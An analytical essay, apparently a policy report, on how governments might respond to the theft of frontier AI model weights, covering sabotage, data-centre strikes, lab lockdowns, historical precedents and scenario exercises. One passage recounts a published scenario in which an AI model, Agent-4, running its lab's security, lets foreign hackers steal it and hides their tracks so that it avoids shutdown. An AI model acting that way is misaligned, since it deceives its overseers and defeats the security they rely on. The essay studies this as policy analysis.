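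The models AISI tested had completed their task once they controlled the research systems. A saboteur would still have to find the work that mattered, damage it without being noticed, and keep its access while engineers investigated. Nobody has published a test in which an AI does this to an alert research team for months.

### Attackers or defenders?

British officials think AI currently helps cyber attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in September 2026 that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an AI a clear signal of success (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He said defenders have no such signal, and a mistaken fix can shut down the system they are trying to protect, so a human has to approve each step.

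Software makers are also using AI to find flaws, and the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a month. As of early November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), but the head of the NCSC warned that one could come within months.

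Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to which side AI favours in cyberspace as a whole.

For a thief's AI programme, however, several of those arguments favour the defender. Defenders can arrange their own network, monitor it and recover from damage. A programme that uses the stolen model only for research has no customers, so it can disconnect from the internet and stop its machines to look for intruders. Chismon's point about mistaken fixes therefore matters less to it than to a bank. The thief can also improve its defences by using the stolen model to search its own software for flaws.

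The attacker's main advantage is that it needs to get in only once and can choose when. A victim with much better unreleased models might exploit that. Without such a lead, its attacks would probably slow an isolated and watchful programme by a few percent, as Dean expects for April 2027. A thief that connected its copy to ordinary company networks would be much more exposed. Dean tentatively expects the advantage to move towards defenders on both sides during 2028.

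### Bombing data centres

Missiles and drones can hit data centres without exploiting software flaws, and since March 2026 they have done so in at least four countries. Iran struck data centres in the Gulf, and Russia then attacked Ukrainian data centres in September. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the Russian attacks cut off 100,000 households and that one in Kyiv killed at least three people.

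Ukraine retaliated in October by knocking out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. One of them, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, was the largest data centre in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile hit a site owned by the Ukrainian company Datagroup. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that the company could not restore it.

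The strikes destroyed equipment that Russia will find hard to replace. The Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which use American chips that Russia can't easily buy. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia was already three to five years behind, which makes the headline of an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), a bold claim. The Council expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further, with little effect on the worldwide race.

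China would be a far larger target. Everlyn and colleagues counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centres there, equivalent to about 380 sites the size of Kaluga. Only some of the data centres hold AI chips, but an attacker would have to know which ones the thief was using.

Suppose the thief has half the leader's computing power, with 40% of it at one site, the share China has at Tianwan in AI 2027 when the Americans retaliate. Destroying that site would leave the thief with 30% of the leader's computing power. If research speed is proportional to computing power and the two started level, the thief would be 4.2 months behind after half a year instead of 3. If speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, it would be 2.7 months behind instead of 1.8. The attack would therefore gain the victim about a month of lead over half a year, but it would mean bombing a nuclear-armed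 state and, in AI 2027's scenario, aiming missiles at buildings beside a nuclear power station.

A larger campaign could do more, especially if it also destroyed power equipment and chip factories. But it would require many strikes deep inside China, and surviving AI chips anywhere in the country could still run the stolen model.

Raids on nuclear sites are an imperfect guide to such a campaign. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Each was a single facility that the owner could not replace quickly, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The owner of a damaged data centre may be able to buy or rent chips elsewhere. A data centre has no nuclear fuel to contaminate its surroundings, but it may also handle payments or hospital records. The strikes on Yandex left Russians struggling to send emails, make payments and find their way around.

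The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a strike has succeeded. A leaked early intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran may have moved before the attack. That stockpile was the part of the programme most like stolen weights, since it was small enough to hide and kept its value even if the factories were destroyed, but unlike weights it could not be copied.

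### Deterring another theft

An attack that fails to undo the theft might still deter further thefts if the thief lost more than it gained. The thief would have to recognise the damage as punishment, which it would not do if it mistook covert sabotage for bad luck. The victim would therefore need to claim responsibility, at least in private, and explain what would prompt further attacks.

Stuxnet suggests that a victim of theft that sabotages the thief's AI programme should expect retaliation. After researchers exposed Stuxnet in 2010, Iran kept enriching uranium and expanded its own hacking forces. American officials blamed Iranian hackers for an attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and for a long series of attacks on American banks. Iran had started its nuclear programme long before Stuxnet, so the case doesn't rule out that the threat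 of sabotage could deter a state from a theft it has yet to attempt.

The end of the Farewell operation is a more promising precedent. Western governments eventually expelled or exposed nearly 200 Soviet officers and sources, according to Weiss. This made further theft harder whether or not it deterred Moscow, and it damaged no Soviet installation. The victim of a weight theft could likewise expel or expose the people who helped the thief, once watching them was no longer useful.

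### How an attack could lead to a wider war

Even cautious sabotage could escalate because the target can't easily distinguish it from spying or from preparation for war. An intruder in a network can copy files one day and delete them the next. If Chinese engineers found American software in a data centre that served both DeepCent and the armed forces, they could not be sure whether it was meant to slow AI research or to blind Chinese commanders.

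AI agents make accidents of this kind more likely. Martin's September report notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. If an agent attacking a rival's AI programme similarly went beyond its target, it might disable a power grid or a military network that the attacking government had not chosen to target.

Retaliating against American data centres would probably be a poor choice for China. China has about 21% as much AI computing power as the United States, and if each country destroyed a tenth of the world's total on the other's soil, China would be left with 8% as much. Chinese leaders who wanted to restore the balance would look for a way to hurt the United States more. One option is a quarantine of Taiwan, where TSMC's factories make most of the chips in American data centres. This could cut off new supplies,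 though the chips already installed would keep running. A quarantine would also seriously hurt China, which buys chips from Taiwan and trades heavily through the waters around it.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026 simulated a US-China crisis involving cyberattacks. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing against members of two US House committees. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and American intelligence detecting preparations for a cyberattack. It didn't include a theft of weights, but players who had just seen China steal a model would have had another reason to expect the worst.

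In *AI 2027*, the Americans begin their cyberattacks while both countries are moving forces around Taiwan. A Chinese commander who lost contact with a data centre as American ships approached might reasonably conclude that a war over the island had begun. The American president could call Beijing to explain that the attack was only a response to the theft, but Chinese leaders might not believe it, because an American government planning a surprise attack would have reason to say the same thing.

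## Tighter security and faster development at home

A government can also respond to a theft with measures at home. It can tighten security at the country's AI laboratories to protect the next model, take control of the laboratories, or speed up research to restore its lead. It can start before anyone has identified the thief, because a laboratory that has lost one model needs better security whoever took it. But strict security slows research, and faster research soon produces another model worth stealing, with less time for safety tests.

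### Locking down the laboratories

Within days, a company could withdraw most employees' access to the weights, slow the connections out of its data centres, and save its logs before anyone rebuilds the machines. These precautions might stop a thief from using the same route twice. The company would have to do much more to meet SL5, RAND's standard for stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state. *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, calls for data centres with no outside connections and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling secrets, under constant monitoring, and nobody could run code without other people's approval. Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for the machines that run finished models, which would make it very hard for a company to keep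 selling its best model online.

In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, the lockdown also cuts the number of OpenBrain employees with broad access to its recent secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027, two months after the theft, and to 100 by the end of the year. OpenBrain can manage with so few because AI is taking over the research. A real company would lose more from such a cut today. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026.

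In the November 2024 workshop that Dean polled, 17 of the 27 specialists who answered (63%) agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the US government helped. Five disagreed. When asked to suppose that the government had made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion, 15 (56%) doubted that it could then bring a whole frontier AI project to SL5 in under six months, and six thought it could. With 27 answers, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points, even if the participants were typical of their profession.

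In January 2025, ten people estimated how the US government would respond if it discovered that China had stolen an AI able to solve all of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would "intervene urgently to bolster security to SL5 within 6 months". The low figure could mean that they doubted the government would act, or that they expected it to act but miss the deadline. The November answers make the second reading plausible. Dean cites the poll in support of a twelve-month estimate, although the question was about six months.

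### When security is worth the delay

Aschenbrenner argues that a lockdown is worthwhile for the country even if it isn't for any one company. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. But if every American laboratory accepts it, the country keeps 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, instead of losing all of it to spies. This would explain why so many workshop participants thought companies would need legal pressure.

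The comparison of 90% with nothing assumes that spies would otherwise take everything at once. A fairer test allows for thefts that fail. Let *d* be the share of its speed that the victim loses to the lockdown, and *s* the thief's pace as a fraction of the victim's normal pace. If the two start level, then after *t* months the victim is ahead by

(1 − *d* − *s*) × *t* with the lockdown, and (1 − *s*) × *t* without it.

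Without the lockdown, there is also a chance *q* that a second theft wipes out the gap at the end of that time. If the lockdown would prevent any such theft, it gives the victim a larger expected lead when

*q* > *d* / (1 − *s*).

| Slowdown from the lockdown | Chance of a second theft that justifies it, thief at half pace | Thief at a fifth of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 13% |
| 25% | 50% | 31% |
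| 50% | 100% | 63% |

A laboratory that has just lost a model to a capable state can easily justify tighter security that slows its work by 10%. A 50% slowdown never makes sense against a thief that develops at half the laboratory's normal speed, because the laboratory would then be no faster than the thief. Lockdowns also sometimes fail, which makes any slowdown harder to justify.

The slowdown depends partly on when the security work starts. Aschenbrenner expects a sudden crackdown to disrupt research much more than security that a company has built up in stages. A government that has just discovered a theft can no longer secure the current model gradually, but it can still begin with the measures that disrupt researchers least, such as limiting how fast data can leave the building.

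### Government control and shared computing power

A government would need power over every laboratory to make them all accept the same slowdown. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and facilities needed for defence contracts. If the government used the act to claim most of the country's AI chips, no company outside its project could train a frontier model, even if the government owned none of the companies. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice without Congress or the courts.

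Pooling chips could offset the slowdown from tighter security. In *AI 2027*, giving OpenBrain its competitors' data centres would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, OpenBrain would become 58% faster. A lockdown that slowed it by a quarter would then still leave it 19% faster than before. The gain would be delayed while engineers adapted OpenBrain's software to unfamiliar machines, and the competitors' own research would stop. The project would also have more buildings to protect. Dean expects American security to lag China's for part of 2027, partly because American data centres are more spread out.

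The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, recommends less drastic help. It proposes that intelligence agencies warn developers about foreign operations against them and that one federal agency take charge of supporting their security. It also warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American leaders do. Officials in that position would learn what a model could do only after it was stolen, but they need to know earlier to decide how much security it should have.

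#### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already shown that it can take a model off the market within a day. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) points out that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after the company agreed to extra safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

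No theft had taken place. Worries about Chinese access to an earlier model played a part, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, that someone had found a way around the model's safety rules.

The department had a weak legal basis for restricting customers' access to Fable and a stronger one for restricting staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department sent one company a confidential letter saying it now needed an export licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. A customer who receives an answer from Fable never sees the weights, so the company may not have exported anything, but an employee who works with the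 weights probably does receive controlled technology. After a theft, officials could therefore more easily defend using the same power to restrict who handles the next model.

Cutting off customers' access to the model after a theft would make little sense. The thief would keep running its copy while American businesses lost access, including security teams that needed the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns more generally that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. An order covering foreign employees could also remove engineers the company needed to investigate the break-in.

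Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before launching it generally. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed one. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it. As of October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) still could not establish which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with allied governments, and these questions would be difficult to settle in the week after a theft.

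#### Planning for a theft in advance

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national AGI project prepare for the theft of its weights. A separate office would write plans for several crises, in as much detail as the plan for nuclear war that the United States kept from 1961 to 2003. The proposal gives few details of the theft plan beyond diplomacy with whoever holds the weights. A useful plan would also have to specify who can halt a training run, which employees keep their access, and what legal power the government will rely on. Otherwise officials would have to improvise, as they seem to have done in June.

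### Less time for safety tests

A victim that wants its lead back may be tempted to skip safety tests on its next model. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe and that one or two months leaves none. If the thief develops AI more slowly than the victim, the victim has more time than those figures suggest. A victim that is *g* months ahead can pause for *g*/*s* months before the thief catches up, where *s* is the thief's pace as a fraction of the victim's. With a two-month lead, the victim can stop to run tests for four months if the thief works at half its pace, or ten months if the thief works at a fifth of its pace.

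Just after a theft, *g* is close to zero, so any pause would put the thief ahead. The victim could build a small lead first and test afterwards, but its research would then rely on models it had not finished testing. It would also have to estimate the thief's pace, which a nervous government would probably overestimate.

Faster research also needs more supervision. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing the work. The paper therefore proposes a hard limit on how much AI may speed up a national project, and a technical board with the legal power to stop the project from training larger models. A president whose country had just lost its lead would be under great pressure to override both the limit and the board.

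Each new model is also another target for theft. Anthropic produced its three unreleased models between August and November 2026. At that rate, it would build about nine more in the year that Dean thinks a company needs to reach SL5. If the government speeds up research before it improves security, the thief may be able to steal the results instead of doing much of the research itself.

### Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

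The closest precedent for speeding up development after a theft is the American hydrogen bomb programme. The spy Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, confessed five months after the first Soviet atomic test, so the effects of the two events are easy to confuse. The order of events suggests that the confession was only part of what prompted President Truman's all-out programme, though Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* credits the confession.

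| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb. Truman tells the public on 23 September |
| September 1949 | American and British investigators come to suspect Fuchs |
| Early October 1949 | Truman apparently hears of the hydrogen bomb for the first time |
| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs signs a confession in London |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to continue |
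| 2–3 February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs, and the public learns of the case |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman approves an all-out programme |

The investigators' evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that they could not reveal in court, so they needed a confession. By the time they had it, the hydrogen bomb had powerful supporters. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949) warned Truman that a congressional committee was preparing to take up the question and some members had returned from the laboratories wanting a top-priority programme. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment",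 but seems to have had little doubt about his decision.

Word of the confession may have reached some officials in Washington before Truman gave his first order on 31 January 1950. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, leave open whether it affected that order. Truman would very likely have issued it anyway, because the debate had already gone so far. The order, set out in a letter, was fairly modest. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and left the commission and the Defense Department to decide the scale and pace of the work.

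The spy case had a clearer effect on the expansion in March. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, so officials had to assume that the Soviets knew whatever the participants had known. In February Herbert Loper, a general who advised the Pentagon on atomic weapons, argued that the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. The Joint Chiefs then asked for an all-out effort. Hirsch and Mathews conclude that the revelations about Fuchs "definitely influenced" Truman's decision to approve that effort. The Soviet test had already led the United States to pursue the bomb, and the theft helps to explain why it then sped up the work.

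#### A crash programme built on a mistake

The secrets that caused the alarm were mostly wrong. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, concluded in a secret 1952 history of the programme that the 1946 ideas had been mistaken on every important point and that a Soviet programme based on them would have failed.

The American programme had started from the same ideas, and the government had committed to a crash effort before anyone had checked whether the design would work. Within months of Truman's first order, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant showed that the planned bomb would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than its supporters had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Bethe thought Ulam could have done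 these calculations earlier, since the data were available.

Los Alamos also put most of its staff on a six-day week and replaced some of its model tests and detailed calculations with full-scale explosions. The planners knew this would make failed tests more likely. The design that worked came from an idea Ulam and Edward Teller developed in early 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The extra staff and money probably helped, but Bethe attributed the solution largely to a series of accidents.

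Russian documents published since the Cold War complicate Bethe's verdict by showing that Fuchs passed on a later design in 1948. It contained an early version of the method that eventually worked, although Soviet physicists seem not to have recognised its value.

The theft of the atomic bomb design was more useful. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Other historians think it saved less, because the Soviet project was also short of uranium, which a stolen design could not fix. Anyone who stole a model but had too few chips would have a similar problem.

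Secrecy made the American decision harder to question. The New York Review of Books describes most of the people the government consulted as "flying blind". George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. An emergency lockdown after a theft of model weights could likewise exclude the people best able to tell the president that the thief was further behind than he thought.

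A modern government would be better informed than Truman in one respect, because it would still have the stolen model and could test exactly what the thief had gained. It could not test what the thief had built since, and an official in Loper's position would probably base his argument on that. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends keeping the analysts who track a rival's progress separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. That separation would not have been enough in 1950, since Loper didn't work at Los Alamos.

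### How the thief might read these moves

A rival that had stolen a model would probably notice a lockdown quickly, because its spies would lose their access. That loss would also make it harder for the rival to work out the lockdown's purpose. The obvious explanation to the thief would be that the victim was trying to prevent another theft, but a state planning a cyberattack would also disconnect important machines and restrict its staff first, to prepare for retaliation. In *AI 2027*, the White House strengthens OpenBrain's security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in the same month, so a Chinese analyst who took the tighter security as a sign of an attack would have been right.

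Acceleration gives the thief a more lasting reason to worry. Suppose the victim has an even chance of winning a war today. At the costs used earlier for the theory of preventive war, the thief has a reason to attack if it expects that chance to rise above about 83%. If a crash programme would raise it to 90% and ordinary research only to 60%, the thief would have to be at least 78% sure that it faced a crash programme before attacking made sense. If the thief could still see into the laboratories, it might find that the programme was smaller than it feared. A lockdown removes that reassurance, so the danger is greatest when a programme is both fast and hidden.

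Hastings-Woodhouse advises an American project to expect threats of force, up to nuclear strikes, from any nuclear-armed rival that believes the project is close to a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union responded more cautiously to Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* announced the order the day he gave it, in January 1950, and promised that work would continue only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Less than four weeks later, the Soviet government ordered faster work on its own hydrogen bomb, which it had begun studying years earlier. It was in no position to attack the United States at the time. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness.

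Washington could reduce the risk of a misreading by telling Beijing what it was doing. A message that the laboratories were tightening security because of the theft would reveal little that China wouldn't soon notice anyway, and the incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 would be a natural way to send it. A message about acceleration would be harder to write, since the purpose of a crash programme is to get ahead. If the project paused instead, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests telling China so and, ideally, giving it verifiable evidence of the dangerous abilities that prompted the pause, though a government that had just lost a model to China would find that very hard to do.

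## Why weight theft recurs in crisis scenarios and exercises

Several published scenarios about AGI contain a theft much like the one in *AI 2027*. Seeing the same event repeatedly may lead readers to think it likely, which is more reasonable if the writers arrived at it separately than if they borrowed it from one another or needed it to make a plot work. It also matters how many scenarios reach a crisis without any theft.

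### Scenarios with a theft

*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five possible futures with two endings each. In one, "Arms race", China's Ministry of State Security plans to break into FrontierAI, the leading American company, but waits for better models because it expects to succeed only once. Early in 2027 it copies the weights of several recent systems with help from an insider who has worked at the company for two years.

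American officials quickly discover the theft and decide not to tell the public. They spy more widely on China's AI industry, investigate the finances and personal ties of staff at the top American companies, and begin a covert hacking campaign. A month later, Washington punishes China by barring European firms from selling it chipmaking equipment or spare parts. It does not warn the EU beforehand, and the ban causes a dispute between the allies.

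By June 2027 China has caught up, although it has trouble running the copies efficiently. It fears that someone has poisoned their training data, so it keeps them out of military operations and uses them only to speed up the training of its own models. A thief that distrusts its copy gains less than the model's abilities would suggest. China then falls somewhat behind again because it lacks infrastructure and the know-how that engineers gain only through practice. American hackers do serious damage only in February 2028, about a year after the theft, when they cut much of the power to China's main AI site and delay its work by a month. One ending is a war over Taiwan, and the other is a nuclear standoff followed by a fragile truce.

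The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, returned to weight theft in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and China steals from OpenBrain twice. The first theft, of Agent-2, is "not subtle", and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three American companies.

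Nobody in the United States notices the second theft, in October 2027. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security and has its own goals. To avoid being shut down by the company, it lets the next Chinese break-in succeed and covers the hackers' tracks. The hackers don't know they had help. American intelligence later sees that DeepCent has a far better model than it had less than two months before, but doesn't learn that the theft is the reason. The president, also unaware of the theft, responds to the improvement by forcing OpenBrain to sell most of its chips to a domestic competitor with a more trustworthy model.

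| Scenario | Who steals what | Does the victim notice? | Response | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | China steals Agent-2 | Within hours | Cyberattacks, tighter security, forces near Taiwan | China is two months behind in August 2027, compared with six in mid-2026 |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Arms race", 2025 | China steals several FrontierAI models | Quickly | Public silence, counter-espionage, hacking, export controls | China catches up by June 2027, then slips back |
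| Centre for Future Generations, "Licensed utopia", 2025 | A state outside a global AI treaty tries to steal a model and fails | Yes | Treaty members suspend new licences and tighten security | Important secrets leak, but no weights |
| AI Futures Project, first theft, 2026 | China steals Agent-2 | Yes | Government security staff at three companies | China closes a gap of more than six months |
| AI Futures Project, second theft, 2026 | China steals Agent-4, with the model's help | No | Forced merger of American projects after China's jump | China leads until December 2027 |

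### Crises that start without a theft

Other scenarios start a crisis in different ways. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials advising the president. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per run.

RAND publishes the results in a series of reports. Three reports in *Infinite Potential* cover the scenarios Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). RAND also published a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, in March 2026. A separate programme for European officials, run with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, produced RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on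 AI safety and cyber misuse*.

| Exercise | Runs | What starts the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | 6 | China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already done so |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | 4 | Rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack |
| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | 10 | Someone releases a virus generated with AI |
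| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China has a better model for hacking than the United States |
| European exercises (RAND) | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks. An equally capable open-weight model then appears |

None of these five exercises begins with a stolen model. Weight theft is also absent from both scenarios for 2028 in Anthropic's policy paper and from three of the five futures described by the Centre for Future Generations. In one of those three, AI stops improving; in another, a few American companies come to dominate the world economy; in the third, AI takes over its own development.

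Theft has a smaller role in *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. The report grew out of a workshop that CIGI and the Canadian government held in Ottawa in March 2025 for about 30 people, including intelligence officials. It combines five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 possible futures, and examines five of them. It lists six reasons why many developers might end up with similar models, including distillation, companies publishing their weights, and weak security that lets thieves take them. Theft is therefore a condition that shapes the race over years, whereas in *AI 2027* it happens on a particular morning.

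Theft of weights is therefore common in long stories about a race between the United States and China, but much less common in short exercises for officials. The format may explain part of the difference, because an author covering several years needs to show how the race changes, while the designer of a two-hour exercise needs one shock that participants can grasp in a few minutes. Many other scenarios exist, so we can't tell from these counts how common theft is across the genre.

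### What players do

Players choose theft for themselves in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and a team can take two policy actions per turn, secretly if it likes. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

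Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in these games. It could decide the outcome late in a game, because one side often led in AI research while the other had become better at hacking. The victims frequently didn't expect it, and discovered near the end that years of work had also benefited their opponents. Some teams then attacked and others opened negotiations. Sometimes nobody responded, and both sides finished their AI.

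Military action came mostly from the side that was behind in the AI race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing its AI. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. This slowed the American companies but seldom decided who won the race.

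The behaviour of the trailing teams fits the theory of preventive war, but it is less informative about a government that was ahead until a thief took its model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard theft as one of the most likely causes of a conventional or nuclear war near the end of an AI race. They base this judgement on facilitating many games, but they don't say how many wars followed a theft. They also came to think that an agreement guaranteeing the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical, because a trailing state would then have less to fear from losing. Players reached few agreements to slow down or share the work, and those often failed because someone cheated.

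Predd and colleagues report that RAND's players in Two Moonshots disagreed mainly about how much it matters who gets AGI first. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures and were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of the AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Before settling this, the players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically believable. A cabinet that had just learned of a theft would probably divide in the same way, since officials who think a lead is temporary have less reason to fight over losing it.

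Cyber Surprise puts Americans in the trailing position that China usually occupies in written scenarios. Faced with a superior Chinese model for hacking, the players favoured acquiring or disrupting it while the United States built its own. Acquiring the model would mean stealing it unless China agreed to hand it over, so the American participants were drawn to the same act that *AI 2027* attributes to China.

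In one of the AI Futures Project's own tabletop games, players gave China a government that was very worried about the dangers of AI and wanted a pause. It had little to offer an American government that was ahead in chips and didn't share its concern. During the game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. A war that began with attacks on data centres could therefore give both countries a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

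Games like these are weak evidence of what states would do, and the share of games with a theft is not an estimate of how likely theft is. Players of Intelligence Rising steal partly because the rules encourage it by giving every team a stock of "cyber power" and offering technologies that include automated hacking. Most of the players came from Europe and the United States, so the Chinese government in the game behaves as Westerners imagine it would. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. In RAND's exercises, staff choose the crisis in advance, and players don't face the real consequences of a bad decision, such as losing an election or a city. Girven describes the aim of these exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". A game can reveal a course of events that its designers had overlooked or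 a question that officials can't answer.

### Experts expect a theft

The simplest explanation is that the people who write these scenarios and exercises think theft is likely. Many people who work on AI security agree. In Dean's poll of November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents, or 78%, expected such a theft from an American company before 2030. Even if they had been a random sample of their profession, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. The 78% is also not the probability of a theft, because the poll would have given the same result if 21 respondents had each put the chance at 55% and the other six had put it below 50%.

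The poll took place five months before *AI 2027* appeared, so the scenario can't have created the opinion. By then, players of Intelligence Rising had been stealing models and secrets in the game for years. Both facts suggest that *AI 2027* used an idea that informed people already found plausible.

Scenario writers prefer stolen weights to other losses even though some of those losses are more likely. Algorithmic secrets are easier to steal, and American agencies say that distillation is already under way. *AI 2027* includes the theft of algorithmic secrets, but the White House orders cyberattacks only after the weights are stolen.

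### A rival with fewer chips needs help to stay in the race

A scenario about a close race has to explain how China keeps up despite its shortage of chips, and theft is a convenient explanation. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario "Arms race", Chinese leaders conclude that having the American weights "would instantly level the playing field".

The think tank's other futures offer a rough test, because the same people wrote them. In "Big AI", China steals nothing and American chip restrictions hold. Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, and fears of an arms race recede that summer. In "Take-off", China also steals nothing but stays close to the Americans, because its leading company has more efficient methods and an alliance with a domestic technology giant that multiplies its computing power by five. To write a close race, then, the think tank needs either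 a theft or another way for China to keep up.

The thief also tends to be the side that is behind. China trails in *AI 2027*, in "Arms race" and before both thefts in the later AI Futures scenario. In "Licensed utopia", the would-be thief is a state that the AI treaty has shut out. In Cyber Surprise, the United States trails and the American players want the Chinese model.

This explanation has strong support, but it doesn't make real theft less likely. The chip shortage that gives scenario writers a reason to include a theft would also give a Chinese leader a reason to order one.

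### A story needs an event with a date

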